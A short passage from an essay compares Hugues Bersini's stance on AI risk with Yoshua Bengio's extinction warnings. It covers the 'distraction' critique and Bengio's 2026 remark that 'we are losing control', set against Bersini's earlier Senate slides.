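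Critics of the extinction warnings often argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions about loans or parole. Bersini does not accuse Bengio or anyone else of this, either in *Retour vers demain* or in Hannaert and Jousset's summary of his farewell talk. His own priorities would fit the distraction argument well, but they do not commit him to the claim that the warnings do harm.

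Bengio had become blunter by September 2026. "We are losing control," he told Agence France-Presse in an interview that Boursorama published as *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026). He asked for guardrails and said the issue was international. Bersini had also started from a loss of control in his Senate slides eight years earlier, but he included algorithms in the remedy.
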